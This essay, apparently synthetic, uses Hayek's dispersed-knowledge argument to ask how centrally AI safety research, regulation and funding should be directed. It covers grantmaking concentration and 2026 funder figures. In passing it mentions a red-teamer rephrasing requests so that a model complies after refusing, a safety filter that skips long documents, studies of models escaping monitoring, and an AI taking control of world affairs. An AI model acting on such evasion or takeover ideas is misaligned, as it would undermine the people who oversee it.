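# Dispersed Knowledge, the Socialist Calculation Debate and the Case for Decentralized AI Safety

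## The calculation debate and the question it raises for AI safety

The socialist calculation debate was a dispute among economists, at its height from 1920 to the late 1940s, about whether a state that owned a country's land, mines and factories could run them rationally. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, began it by arguing that such a state could not compare the costs of its plans. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, then argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and that no authority can collect them all. His argument bears on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because companies, funders and governments must similarly decide how much of that effort a single authority should direct and how much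 to leave to the people who do the work.

Everyone in the debate accepted planning in the everyday sense, such as a baker ordering next week's flour. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that the dispute was over whether one authority should draw up a single plan for the whole economic system, which is central planning, or many separate people should make their own plans and fit them to one another's. Henderson (2024), in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"*, explains that Hayek spelled this out because supporters of central planning used to answer their critics by asking whether they thought planning unnecessary.

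Few proposals for AI concern a whole economy, so the broader term "central direction" is more useful here. It means that one authority decides what many actors do, instead of each deciding within general rules. A speed limit is a general rule, whereas a ministry that assigned every driver a route would be directing centrally.

### Mises and the missing prices

Socialist planning was a current political proposal when Mises wrote his essay. After the First World War the Social Democrats came to power in Vienna, and Otto Neurath, who ran a central planning office in Munich in 1918 and 1919, wanted administrators to plan production in physical quantities, without money. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a history that takes Mises's side, describes his essay as a reply to Neurath. The essay was published in German in 1920 and in English only in 1935, in a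 volume that Hayek edited.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) conceded that citizens of a socialist state could still trade their rations and use money to do so. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, the administration would learn something about what people wanted and could adjust its output. He was even willing to suppose that it knew exactly which goods people needed most urgently. But he objected that it would have no prices for production goods, such as the coal, iron, machines and half-finished parts used to make other things. The community would own all of these, so nobody would buy or sell them.

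Mises illustrated the consequence with a state deciding whether to build a railway, and along which route. The line would save labour and materials in moving some goods, but building and running it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. In a market economy, the builder can use prices to check whether the savings exceed the outlay. Without prices, the planner can list the hours and tonnes spent and saved but has no common unit in which to add them up. The state could still decide by edict, but in Mises's view its decision would rest at best on "vague estimates". The calculation argument is that without market prices for capital goods, nobody can compare the cost of alternative plans.

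Boettke and colleagues give a blunter example, in which platinum might make better rails than steel but engineers don't use it because it costs more. A planner would hardly need prices to avoid that mistake. The argument is stronger for the thousands of closer choices, between two alloys or two routes, where common sense gives no answer.

Socialists of the time proposed counting hours of labour instead of money. Mises answered with an arithmetic example. Product P takes 8 hours of labour and two units of a raw material, while product Q takes 9 hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, so both products require 10 hours in total and are equal when only labour is counted. But P uses twice as much of the material, and if that material is scarce in nature, making P uses up resources of greater total value.

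A second substitute was to let the state's own enterprises trade with one another, so that prices would form when, for example, a coal syndicate sold to an iron syndicate. Mises rejected this, writing that no genuine price could form unless each syndicate owned what it used, in which case the system would no longer be socialism. He gave little argument for this claim at that point in the essay, and it is the claim Lange attacked.

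Mises also limited his claim. Someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable can count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil only through the loss of tourist traffic. Monetary calculation also leaves out health and honour, though Mises thought that people could weigh such things directly because they value them for their own sake. An economy in which nothing changed could manage without calculation. A nationalized firm in a market economy can calculate well enough because it can use prices from the markets around it, but Mises was arguing about an economy with no such markets.

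### Lange's planning board

By the 1930s, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the prices that would balance supply and demand in a socialist economy were the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. Hayek and his London colleague Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that this was unnecessary. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, he and Marek Breit had sketched a scheme in 1934 that organized every industry as a monopoly, before Lange moved to the United States and entered the debate with what he called market socialism.

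In this scheme the state owns industry, but people still choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like. A central planning board announces prices for the goods that factories use. As Boettke and colleagues summarize, managers must charge a price equal to marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and produce at the level where average cost is lowest. The board then observes the results.

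Suppose it starts steel at 100 a tonne. At that price the managers of other industries order 12 million tonnes, while the steelworks find it worthwhile to make only 10 million, and stocks in the warehouses run down. The board raises the price to 110. Some users now switch to timber or put off a project, the steelworks add a shift, and the gap shrinks to a million tonnes. The board raises the price again, and goes on until stocks hold steady. If steel piles up, it does the reverse. In symbols, with D(p) for the quantity demanded at price p and S(p) for the quantity supplied, the rule is:

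- raise p when D(p) > S(p)
- lower p when D(p) < S(p)
- leave p alone when the two are equal.

Mises had said that production goods could have no meaningful prices without private owners. Lange's reply was strong because it described a way to price them under public ownership. The board needed to know only what was in the warehouses, not the details of every factory. Lange thought the result would be better than capitalism, with no private monopolies, no slumps and a more equal distribution of income.

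The weak points of Lange's procedure were less visible at the time. About thirty years later, Lange acknowledged that he had assumed the procedure would settle at the right prices, and that markets themselves sometimes swing without settling. By then he preferred to solve the equations by computer. Also, a manager can follow the instruction to charge marginal cost only if he already knows that cost.

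### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek had begun to work on that last assumption before he applied it to Lange. In *Economics and Knowledge*, an address he gave in November 1936 and published the next year, he complained that economists proved markets reach a balance by assuming that everybody in them already knows everything relevant, which makes the proof trivial. He said the real puzzle was how people who each have only fragments of knowledge arrive at a result that a director could plan only by having all the fragments. He called this the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour, which economists had studied from the beginning.

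In his 1945 paper, Hayek turned the puzzle into an argument against central planning. An economy depends on dispersed knowledge, which many people hold in pieces and no one holds in full. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to become available. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words or data. Hayek argued that the person on the spot has to make the decision if such knowledge is to be used in time. This solves half the problem but creates another, because that person knows very little about the rest of the world.

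His answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. He supposed that somewhere in the world either a new use for tin had appeared or a source of it had failed. A few people know which. Those who see the new opportunity bid tin away from its existing uses, others notice the gap and fill it from elsewhere, and the price rises. A canning firm on another continent, for example, now pays more for tin than it did last month. Its manager has never heard of the new use or the failed mine and doesn't need to, because the price shows that tin has become scarcer relative to other materials, and by how much. The firm uses thinner plate or moves some of its products into glass. Glass then becomes a little more expensive, and its users adjust too. The change spreads to the substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those, and tens of thousands of people economize on tin without anyone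 ordering them to.

A price signal is a price understood as information about how scarce or wanted something is. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. He claimed only that people adjusted in the right direction while knowing very little, not that they adjusted perfectly.

The tin story alone does not refute Lange, because his board would also notice the shrinking stocks of tin and raise its price, and the canner would respond to the official price just as he would to a market one. Hayek and Lange differ over where prices and costs come from. A board has to set one price for a whole class of goods, and Hayek pointed out that central statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, when those differences may be exactly what matters for the decision. The deeper objection, as Boettke and colleagues reconstruct it, is that managers do not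 already know the lowest cost of making something. Firms discover it by trying to undercut each other, and must keep doing so as conditions change. This is discovery by competition, which means finding out what works by letting rivals try different things and keeping what succeeds. Together, these points make up the knowledge argument, that the facts a planner needs are dispersed, often tacit, and partly created by competition.

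Most mid-century economists still thought Lange had won. Boettke and colleagues attribute this partly to Soviet output figures that later proved badly flawed, and partly to a style of theory that treated costs as known from the start. Then the Soviet bloc fell apart, and in 1990 Robert Heilbroner, a prominent left-wing American economist, wrote in *The New Yorker* that "Mises was right".

Soviet planners worked mainly by giving enterprises output targets and never ran Lange's procedure, so their failure is strong evidence against planning by command but only weak evidence against a board that adjusts prices. We also cannot tell from it how much of the failure came from the missing prices that worried Mises, the scattered knowledge that worried Hayek, or the ordinary effects of dictatorship.

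### Four things an authority might direct

AI safety includes many kinds of work. Researchers look for training methods that make an AI system do what its makers intend, and try to understand how it works internally. Testers check whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people who oversee it. Others protect models from theft, watch for misuse, or draft laws and technical standards.

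Much of this happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test the models. Foundations and individual donors pay for research at universities and non-profits. Governments also fund research, run testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and make the rules. These organizations and the models' users know different things. A developer knows how it trained its model, an evaluator that has tested models from several companies knows which failures recur, and a hospital that uses a model knows which of the model's mistakes its nurses catch.

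The comparison with Hayek is easy to draw, but the argument applying it to AI safety exists only in scattered pieces. In the winter of 2024–25, a user named GravitasGalore asked in the open thread of LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, whether anyone had "deeply engaged" with Hayek's 1945 essay in relation to AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend). GravitasGalore wanted pointers to existing work before taking the idea further.

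Economists have written more on the related question of whether AI could make central planning work after all. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, who expects data and AI to make the planned economy "increasingly big". In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model how AI might weaken the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot; Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* takes the opposite view. Acemoglu (2023) comes closer to safety because he is concerned with regulation. He notes that people have used Hayek's critique for decades to object to all kinds of rules, and suggests that AI may have changed the situation. Whether planners should direct AI, however, is a separate question from what AI can do for them.

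What the authority is supposed to direct also matters a great deal. The mildest case is safety research and its funding, where the planner would be a dominant foundation, a government research agency, or a committee that sets the field's agenda. Researchers have the local knowledge, such as which experiment nearly worked and which popular idea their own group has quietly given up on. Little of it fits into a grant application. This kind of planner directs research by funding it, and a researcher who disagrees can look for money elsewhere as long as there are other funders.

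With public rules, the planner is a legislature or regulator, possibly an international one. The relevant knowledge belongs to developers' engineers and security staff, outside evaluators, and the businesses and public services that use AI systems. Public rules can still leave some decisions to developers. A law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause leaves each to find its own precautions, whereas if the law specifies tests, pass marks and training methods, the regulator has made those choices for all of them. The usual economic reason for such laws is an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside the decision for which the decider is neither charged nor paid. Mises's waterfall is an example if the people who loved the view get nothing from the waterworks.

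A more drastic proposal is to put all development of the most advanced AI into one project, under a government or a group of governments. The project's management would then be the planner. The people with the relevant knowledge are the customers and staff of the rival developers that the project would absorb or close, and those staff have made different bets about how to build these systems and make them safe. The project could still buy chips and hire engineers at market prices, like Mises's nationalized firm and unlike his socialist state, but it would lose the rivalry between developers. This would be a monopoly, which Hayek described as a halfway house between central planning and competition that many people talk about but "few like when they see it".

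The last possibility is that a single AI system comes to control the world's affairs, either because people hand over control or because the system takes it. Writers on AI risk call a single decision-maker at this level a singleton. The planner is the AI system, or whoever commands it, and the local knowledge at stake is everyone's. Only this case matches the scale that Mises and Hayek considered, a whole economy with no independent markets outside it. The planner's abilities might also far exceed those of any board they imagined. A serious mistake by such a planner could be an irreversible error, one whose damage cannot be repaired, so that nobody can learn from it in time. A common reason for wanting to put AI under a single authority is the fear that one careless developer among many could make the same kind of error.

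## Why a central planner lacks the knowledge it needs

The case against central direction follows the same steps whether the authority is a foundation with a research budget or the management of a single world AI project. Hayek never listed the steps, and the one about misreporting owes most to later economists. Put together, the argument runs:

1. To direct many people's work well, an authority needs the facts on which good decisions about that work depend.
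2. Many of those facts are dispersed, and they change quickly.
3. Some are tacit, so the people who have them cannot fully report them.
4. Some do not exist until competition produces them.
5. Some people would gain by misreporting what they know.
6. The authority will therefore decide without much of the knowledge it needs.
7. People who decide for themselves within general rules will use more of that knowledge, and will get better results.
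8. A central plan also needs an agreed ranking of ends, and people do not agree on one.
9. Therefore most decisions should stay with the many people who do the work.

When people complain that an authority is ignorant, it usually asks for better reports. How well that works depends on why it lacks a particular fact.

### Facts in many hands

Hayek thought economists overlooked dispersed knowledge because they studied totals, which hardly change from month to month although people are constantly adjusting. Even a large, highly mechanized factory keeps running because it can buy roof tiles or stationery at short notice and switch suppliers when one fails to deliver. A ministry that had to approve the switch would first need to hear about the failure and then find out who had tiles to spare that day.

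*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's account to software teams. One developer knows that a temporary data store keeps users' information for 72 hours after they ask for it to be deleted. Another knows that the data used to train a model underrepresents a particular group. Whether either fact matters depends on who will use the system and for what. The managers and customers know this, but the developers may not. All the knowledge needed to spot the harm is spread across the organization, and no one person has all of it.

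A safety regulator would be even further from the knowledge it needs. An engineer at a frontier developer might know that the filter for questions about dangerous viruses skips very long documents, because checking them was slow. A government biologist might know that the most dangerous laboratory instructions are very long, but the two have no reason to contact each other.

The authority can learn a lot from reports, because it can ask for any fact that can be written down and stays true for long enough. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. This is a large concession for AI safety, since much of the field's knowledge is scientific. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers would be as useful in London as in San Francisco, and an agency could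 learn it by reading a paper. But the agency could not learn from that paper which faults each of this month's models has in each customer's system.

Gogoll points out that even when the facts are easy to write down, developers do not know which ones to report, because they lack the context to tell which ones matter. They could follow an instruction to report anything with ethical implications only if they already had the knowledge it is supposed to collect. The engineer in the virus example would mention the long documents only if the form had a question about them, and whoever wrote the form would have to suspect the problem already to include one. If the form required every detail, the one useful line would be buried among thousands. Gogoll allows that some senior engineers have learned enough about customers and regulation to see such connections themselves, but they take that understanding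 with them when they leave, and it helps less when they move to an unfamiliar product.

### Know-how that does not fit in a report

Hayek described tacit knowledge in more detail in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He said that much of what makes a person useful is an ability to notice certain conditions, rather than skills they could list for a government agency. A dealer in second-hand machinery may hear that a lathe is worn without being able to describe the sound.

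Some safety testing depends on skill that a written report doesn't convey. Developers employ red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults before others do. Suppose one of them has spent months getting models to give instructions they are supposed to refuse. She can often tell from the wording of a refusal that the model will comply if she asks differently. She can report every attack that worked, and the developer can block those attacks. But a regulator who receives her list doesn't acquire her sense of what to try next, which testing the next model will require.

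A longer form will not solve this, but personal contact might. Ryan and O'Connor, cited by Gogoll, studied 46 small and medium-sized software companies and found that tacit knowledge spread mainly through good personal contact between colleagues. An agency could hire the red-teamer, or have its own staff work beside her for a year. That is practical for a testing body with a few dozen specialists, but much less so for an authority directing a whole field, which would have to do the same for every skill the field relies on. The authority could instead let her decide what to test, but then it would no longer be directing that part of the work.

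### Facts that competition produces

An authority that somehow received every known fact and skill would still lack whatever nobody had yet discovered. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek argued that competition is worth its considerable cost only because we do not know the result beforehand. It would be absurd to hold a sporting event or an examination if everyone already knew the result. Because the result is unknown, competition has to disappoint some of the people who take part.

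Suppose one firm makes bicycle frames by welding steel and another by moulding carbon fibre. Neither knows how cheap its method could become until it has to match the other's prices. A planner who asked both for their lowest possible cost would get sincere but wrong answers. Boettke and colleagues compare setting prices without a market to knowing the score of a match before the teams have played.

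Don Lavoie, an American economist of the Austrian school, put the knowledge problem at the centre of the calculation debate in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). He argued that the market socialists had never answered Mises, because their models left competitors with nothing to discover. In *National Economic Planning*, published the same year, he wrote that "knowledge problem" was simply his own name for what Mises had called the calculation problem. Treating the two as one makes sense for an economy, where firms discover costs through prices. It fits AI safety less well, because researchers can make discoveries without prices for their results. Lavoie knew this, and Boettke and colleagues report that he used scientists as an example of people who follow rival hunches and correct one another through journals and conferences, with no plan for what they will find.

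Robert Bideleux reviewed Lavoie's history of the debate, *Rivalry and Central Planning*, favourably but complained that it left out Yugoslavia, where workers managed their own firms. The omission matters because Yugoslavia might show whether competing firms can make discoveries without private owners. According to the foreword to the book's 2015 reissue, Lavoie's student David Prychitko later argued that the Yugoslav system still lacked the knowledge needed to decide on investment.

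Nobody yet knows which training methods will keep an AI model honest as it becomes more capable. One developer may train its models on written principles and another on people's ratings of the models' answers. A committee could collect both developers' reasons without learning which method will fail. It finds out when someone trains a model each way and outsiders try to break both. A single project that chose written principles at the start might never learn how well ratings would have worked.

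Hayek's argument that competition discovers knowledge is a strong objection to an authority that picks one approach, but only a weak objection to one that funds several. His own examples of useful contests include government contracts and prizes for poems, which both have an organizer. The organizer cannot know who will win, but can set the task, pay several entrants and judge the results. A research agency could likewise fund four teams to try different approaches to one problem, provided it could recognize success and resist choosing the winner early. Competition also does not discover everything that matters, because companies look hardest for what customers will pay for, which may be a faster model rather than a more honest one.

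### Reasons to misreport

Hayek mostly left motives aside. Boettke and colleagues say he assumed that everyone, planners included, had the best of intentions. His socialist opponents ruled the subject out. Evan Durbin, an economist at the London School of Economics, wrote in his lecture notes on planning, "No truck with incentive talk." In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked why people would tell a planner the truth, a question both sides had passed over. His work founded mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people would produce it.

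In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives the example of a seller with one object. It is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer. Each knows his or her own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them.

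Suppose the object is worth $0 to the seller and the buyer is honest. If the seller is honest too, he gets $10 from a buyer who values it at $20 and $50 from one who values it at $100. His expected profit is

½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = $30.

If he claims that it is worth $80 to him, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer:

½ × 0 + ½ × 90 = $45.

So the seller does better by lying, and the same arithmetic holds for a buyer who values the object at $100. If both lie, the mediator sees a seller asking for at least $80 and a buyer offering at most $20, and recommends no sale, although a sale would have created $100 of value.

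Myerson then changes the rules so that lying brings no gain. When the seller reports $0 and the buyer $100, they still trade at $50. When only one of them admits to being eager, the price moves to the limit of what the reluctant one would accept ($20 for a reluctant buyer, $80 for a reluctant seller), and the mediator allows the sale only five times in six. The eager seller now expects $33.33 whether he is honest (½ × ⅚ × 20 + ½ × 50) or lies (½ × ⅚ × 80), so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both does not happen. No rules of this symmetrical kind can secure honest reports with fewer lost sales.

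An AI regulator would face sellers of this sort. If it requires a safety test only where the test is cheap, a developer who could run it cheaply gains by claiming that it is ruinously expensive. If it delays dangerous models, developers have a reason not to look too hard for danger. In these cases the information exists and the developer could write it down, so the regulator can improve matters by giving developers more reason to be honest. It can inspect companies, fine them for false reports, protect employees who speak up, or promise not to punish self-reported faults. These measures also have drawbacks, since the promise, for example, lets some carelessness go unpunished.

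Of the four obstacles, misreporting is the weakest argument against central direction in particular, because two people who haggle without a mediator also bluff and miss sales that would benefit both. Myerson explains a general result called the revelation principle, which says that a trustworthy mediator could reproduce the outcome of any institution. The mediator asks everyone for the truth, works out what each person would have said and done in the original institution, including any lies, and tells each person to do what they would have ended up doing there. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator, because anyone who did would also have gained by behaving differently in the original institution.

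The result assumes that people can report what they know, but they can't report tacit knowledge or knowledge they haven't yet discovered. It also assumes a trustworthy mediator. In another of Myerson's examples, a government is tempted to seize investors' capital, so it gets little investment unless it can credibly promise not to seize it.

### Whether separate actors would do better

A planner's ignorance does not by itself show that markets do better, because the knowledge problem affects all human action. Econlib's *Don Lavoie on the Continuing Relevance of the Knowledge Problem* makes this point and adds that people's surroundings differ in how well they correct mistakes. Lavoie did not think that markets ever fully coordinate people's plans. He claimed only that the market process "uses more knowledge than any single agent or organization can command", in a passage reprinted in DBx's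 *Quotation of the Day* (2017).

Economists have worked out when that claim is true of markets. *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015) reviews the results, which concern people trading goods in fixed supply. If there are *r* goods, each person in a market needs to know *r* prices and report *r* numbers, the amounts he or she wants to buy or sell (strictly *r* − 1, since the last number follows from the others). Any other system that leaves no mutually beneficial trade undone, and makes nobody worse off than at the start, requires people to know or report more. So Hayek was right that markets economize on knowledge, provided there are no significant externalities. He was also right that the market is the only efficient system in which people do best by following its rules honestly, but this also requires very many traders, each too small to affect prices.

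Frontier AI development meets neither condition. The developers are few and large, and a serious accident would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the company responsible. The theorems that support Hayek on ordinary markets therefore do not support decentralized AI safety, which needs its own evidence. This does not make central direction better. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how much of the available knowledge competition has discovered, because that would require knowing the facts already. The only test is to compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. He thought history clearly favoured the former, but AI safety has no comparable history.

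People who decide separately also have to coordinate their decisions. Hayek's canner could do so because he learned what he needed to know about the rest of the world from the price of tin. Gogoll finds no equivalent for ethical knowledge inside software companies. Budgets and performance targets convey part of the information about costs that prices would, but neither reflects the privacy violations caused by a data store until the harm has happened. Gogoll also describes two failures that remain even when the developer on the spot has full authority. Engineers learn to see the data store as a choice between speed and storage costs, so they may never consider privacy. If one does raise it, colleagues may discount her warning because they trust her judgment about code but not about ethics.

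Keeping up with everyone else also takes time. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note whose writer calls the idea "seriously underbaked", suggests that decentralizing may replace one planner facing an insoluble problem with a huge number of people facing an unbearable burden of taking part. If forty safety teams each had to read about the other thirty-nine teams' failed experiments, they might have little time left for their own.

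Finally, the people with the knowledge have to want the right thing. A developer may know better than any regulator that its new model is not ready, and release it anyway because a competitor is about to release one. It may use its local knowledge to judge how long the fault will stay hidden. A researcher choosing her next experiment also knows more about it than anyone else, but if it fails she mainly loses her own time and her funder's money. It is therefore fairly safe to infer from a planner's ignorance that researchers will choose experiments better, but not that developers will make better decisions about releasing dangerous models.

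### Agreement about ends

Hayek also objected that even a planner who knew all the facts would have to decide which needs come first. According to Boettke and colleagues, he argued in *The Road to Serfdom*, his 1944 book on planning and political freedom, that a free society has no single scale of values on which to base that decision. Its members can agree on rules for dealing with one another while wanting quite different things. In the 1968 lecture he contrasted a market with an organization such as a firm, in which everybody has to serve one ranking of ends and only the managers' knowledge counts. He conceded that a market does not ensure that the needs most people think important are met first.

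AI safety looks like an exception, because almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. A fire brigade can plan without the townspeople agreeing on what makes a good life, and perhaps AI safety can be planned the same way. This is largely true of research funding. A foundation whose only purpose is to prevent disasters caused by AI can compare projects by how much each would help, and people with very different values can accept its ranking.

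The agreement does not go much further. Suppose delaying the next generation of models by five years would cut the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, but would also hold up medical treatments that could save a million lives. People who all dread the disaster could still disagree about the delay. They could also disagree about which disaster to fear most. Putting all development into one government project might make a careless release less likely, but it might also make it easier for that government to use AI against its own citizens. A planner of AI development has to settle such questions for everyone, so Hayek's objection becomes stronger as the planner's task grows.

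The argument from knowledge applies again when people disagree about means. Suppose two researchers both want to prevent human extinction. One wants to study the inner workings of models to identify their goals. The other expects such study to fail on capable models and would rather limit what the models can do. Their values are the same, and evidence could in principle settle the dispute. Since nobody knows which approach will work, an authority that chose one would be guessing, and letting both researchers continue is a reasonable response.

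Letting each developer choose its own line of research is reasonable because two lines of research can run side by side. Some other choices about means can't be tried in parallel, such as whether to publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Some people think that publication makes AI safer because more outsiders can then look for faults, while others think that it gives criminals the model. If nine developers hold back and the tenth publishes a model as capable as theirs, criminals still get it. Leaving this decision to each developer therefore lets the one most willing to publish decide for everyone, and the two approaches are never tested against each other. A regulator might also choose wrongly, but decentralization offers no safe way to find out who is right in this case.

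### Room for planning and law

These arguments don't rule out all planning. Firms plan internally, and a frontier developer's managers divide its computers among research teams by instruction rather than by auction. Boettke and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation that negotiating a price for every task is expensive, so a firm takes on tasks until directing one more would cost as much as buying it from outside. Drawing on a 2020 paper by Piano and Rouanet, they argue that the socialists' mistake was to assume that the best number of firms is one. Competition has to discover the right number and size of firms. By the same reasoning, a safety institute with a director and a research plan is consistent with Hayek's argument, as long as other institutes can try something else.

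This argument is also compatible with law, since Hayek's market depends on property, contracts and courts to enforce them. Maskin notes that Hayek opposed privileged monopolies and accepted that markets cannot supply goods that sellers cannot restrict to people who pay. Laws against stealing a model, or against lying to customers about its test results, are general rules of the kind Hayek took for granted, and they leave most decisions to the people who already make them.

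How much an authority needs to know depends on what it tries to decide. A government needs very little local knowledge to bar its armed forces from letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, but it would need a great deal to tell every laboratory which safety experiments to run next year.

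## Choosing and funding safety research

*Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the people who pay for such experiments to Soviet officials trying to find the correct price of every good. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the uses of money and time that do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. The post complained that about a dozen people were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars and that, however clever and hard-working they were, they could not know about every project worth funding.

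A foundation that funds safety research is only partly like Mises's central planners. It pays market prices for researchers' time and computers, so it knows roughly what a project will cost, which Mises argued his planners could not know. But the result usually has no market price. If a team finds a way to tell when a model is lying, usually no one bids for the finding, and the team's reputation among other researchers is only a rough substitute for a price.

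Grantmakers therefore rely on shortcuts. They ask whether somebody they know can vouch for the applicant, whether the applicant has an impressive background, and whether the plan fits their own view of the problem. The writer thought these shortcuts reasonable but worried that every grantmaker was using the same ones. Two anti-virus programs that each detect 90 per cent of viruses will together catch 99 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but only 90 per cent if they miss the same ones. Similarly, if ten grantmakers all know the same people, all ten may overlook a talented applicant who lives far from San Francisco and did not attend a famous university.

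The post suggested adding more funders, not abolishing the central ones, which its writer thought were doing well. One way it suggested was regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to award as they see fit.

Several replies objected that some projects do harm. A study of how models might escape monitoring could teach someone to build a model that does. With many independent funders, such a project has many chances to find one willing to support it. Another commenter answered that this harm has to be weighed against the good projects a central funder misses, and that nobody knows which loss is larger. The original poster accepted the objection for hazardous fields and proposed trying new methods elsewhere. One commenter wanted more grantmakers for global health and farm animals, but not for AI safety.

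A different reply defended small groups because they know more. The commenter pointed out that nobody hires from a LinkedIn profile alone, and that a grantmaker about to spend millions on a new institute also needs to know what its founder is like to work with. Three to five close colleagues can share that sort of information more easily than a hundred strangers. What people will say in confidence is local knowledge too, and they share it most readily with people they trust, so here the knowledge argument favors small groups. This is a good reason to let a few people decide on a $20 million institute, but it matters much less for a $20,000 grant to a student, where a mistake would waste far less money.

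Evidence on how much the central funders were missing is limited. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team tried to find out which opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is only weak evidence against the idea that funders had overlooked a large stock of good work, because people who expect a refusal may never get a project ready, and a team looking for its own mistakes will tend to use the same shortcuts again.

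### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a small funding platform, estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. The bulletin's estimates for all the funders in its main list total about $566 million, so Coefficient provided roughly 72 per cent of that.

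For 2026 the same list adds up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for $1 billion, or 54 per cent. These figures are rough because Coefficient's billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and several entries are only plans. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is listed at $250 million, but by 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Still, Coefficient's share seems to be falling while the total grows quickly.

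The field is also less varied than the list suggests, because some of the funders share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round. Tallinn is paying $34 million of that and Moskovitz the other $29 million. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to newcomers, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025.

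Individual organizations can depend heavily on the largest donor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from SFF in October 2026 on its donations page, *Support us*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Such dependence can matter even if Coefficient gives no orders, because a research director who knows that one office decides whether her staff have jobs next year will think about what that office likes.

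The new money may far exceed the old. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities also hope for it, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. But 1 per cent of the founders' pledge would exceed Coefficient's whole budget for catastrophic risks this year.

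More donors will help with blind spots only if they think differently from the current ones. Many of the new donors will have worked at the same company and heard the same arguments about which dangers matter. They will also own shares in it, which may make them less willing to fund its critics. Some funders have rules against such conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default donates the shares it gets from investing in AI companies to a malaria charity. These rules address financial interests, but not people's habit of funding what their colleagues find plausible.

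The donors' fortunes may also fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation all have much of their wealth in AI. If AI share prices collapsed, a laboratory with five funders might lose all five in the same month.

### When one approval should be enough

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how having one route to approval or several affects which projects go ahead, with markets and bureaucracies in mind. In what they called a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can launch it, as any one bank can lend to a new business that the others have turned down.

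Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |

With a hundred good projects and a hundred bad ones, changing the rule from "both must approve" to "either may approve" funds 32 more of each. If a good project gains G and a bad one loses L, the net gain from the change is 32G − 32L. Requiring both approvals is therefore better when a bad project loses more than a good one gains.

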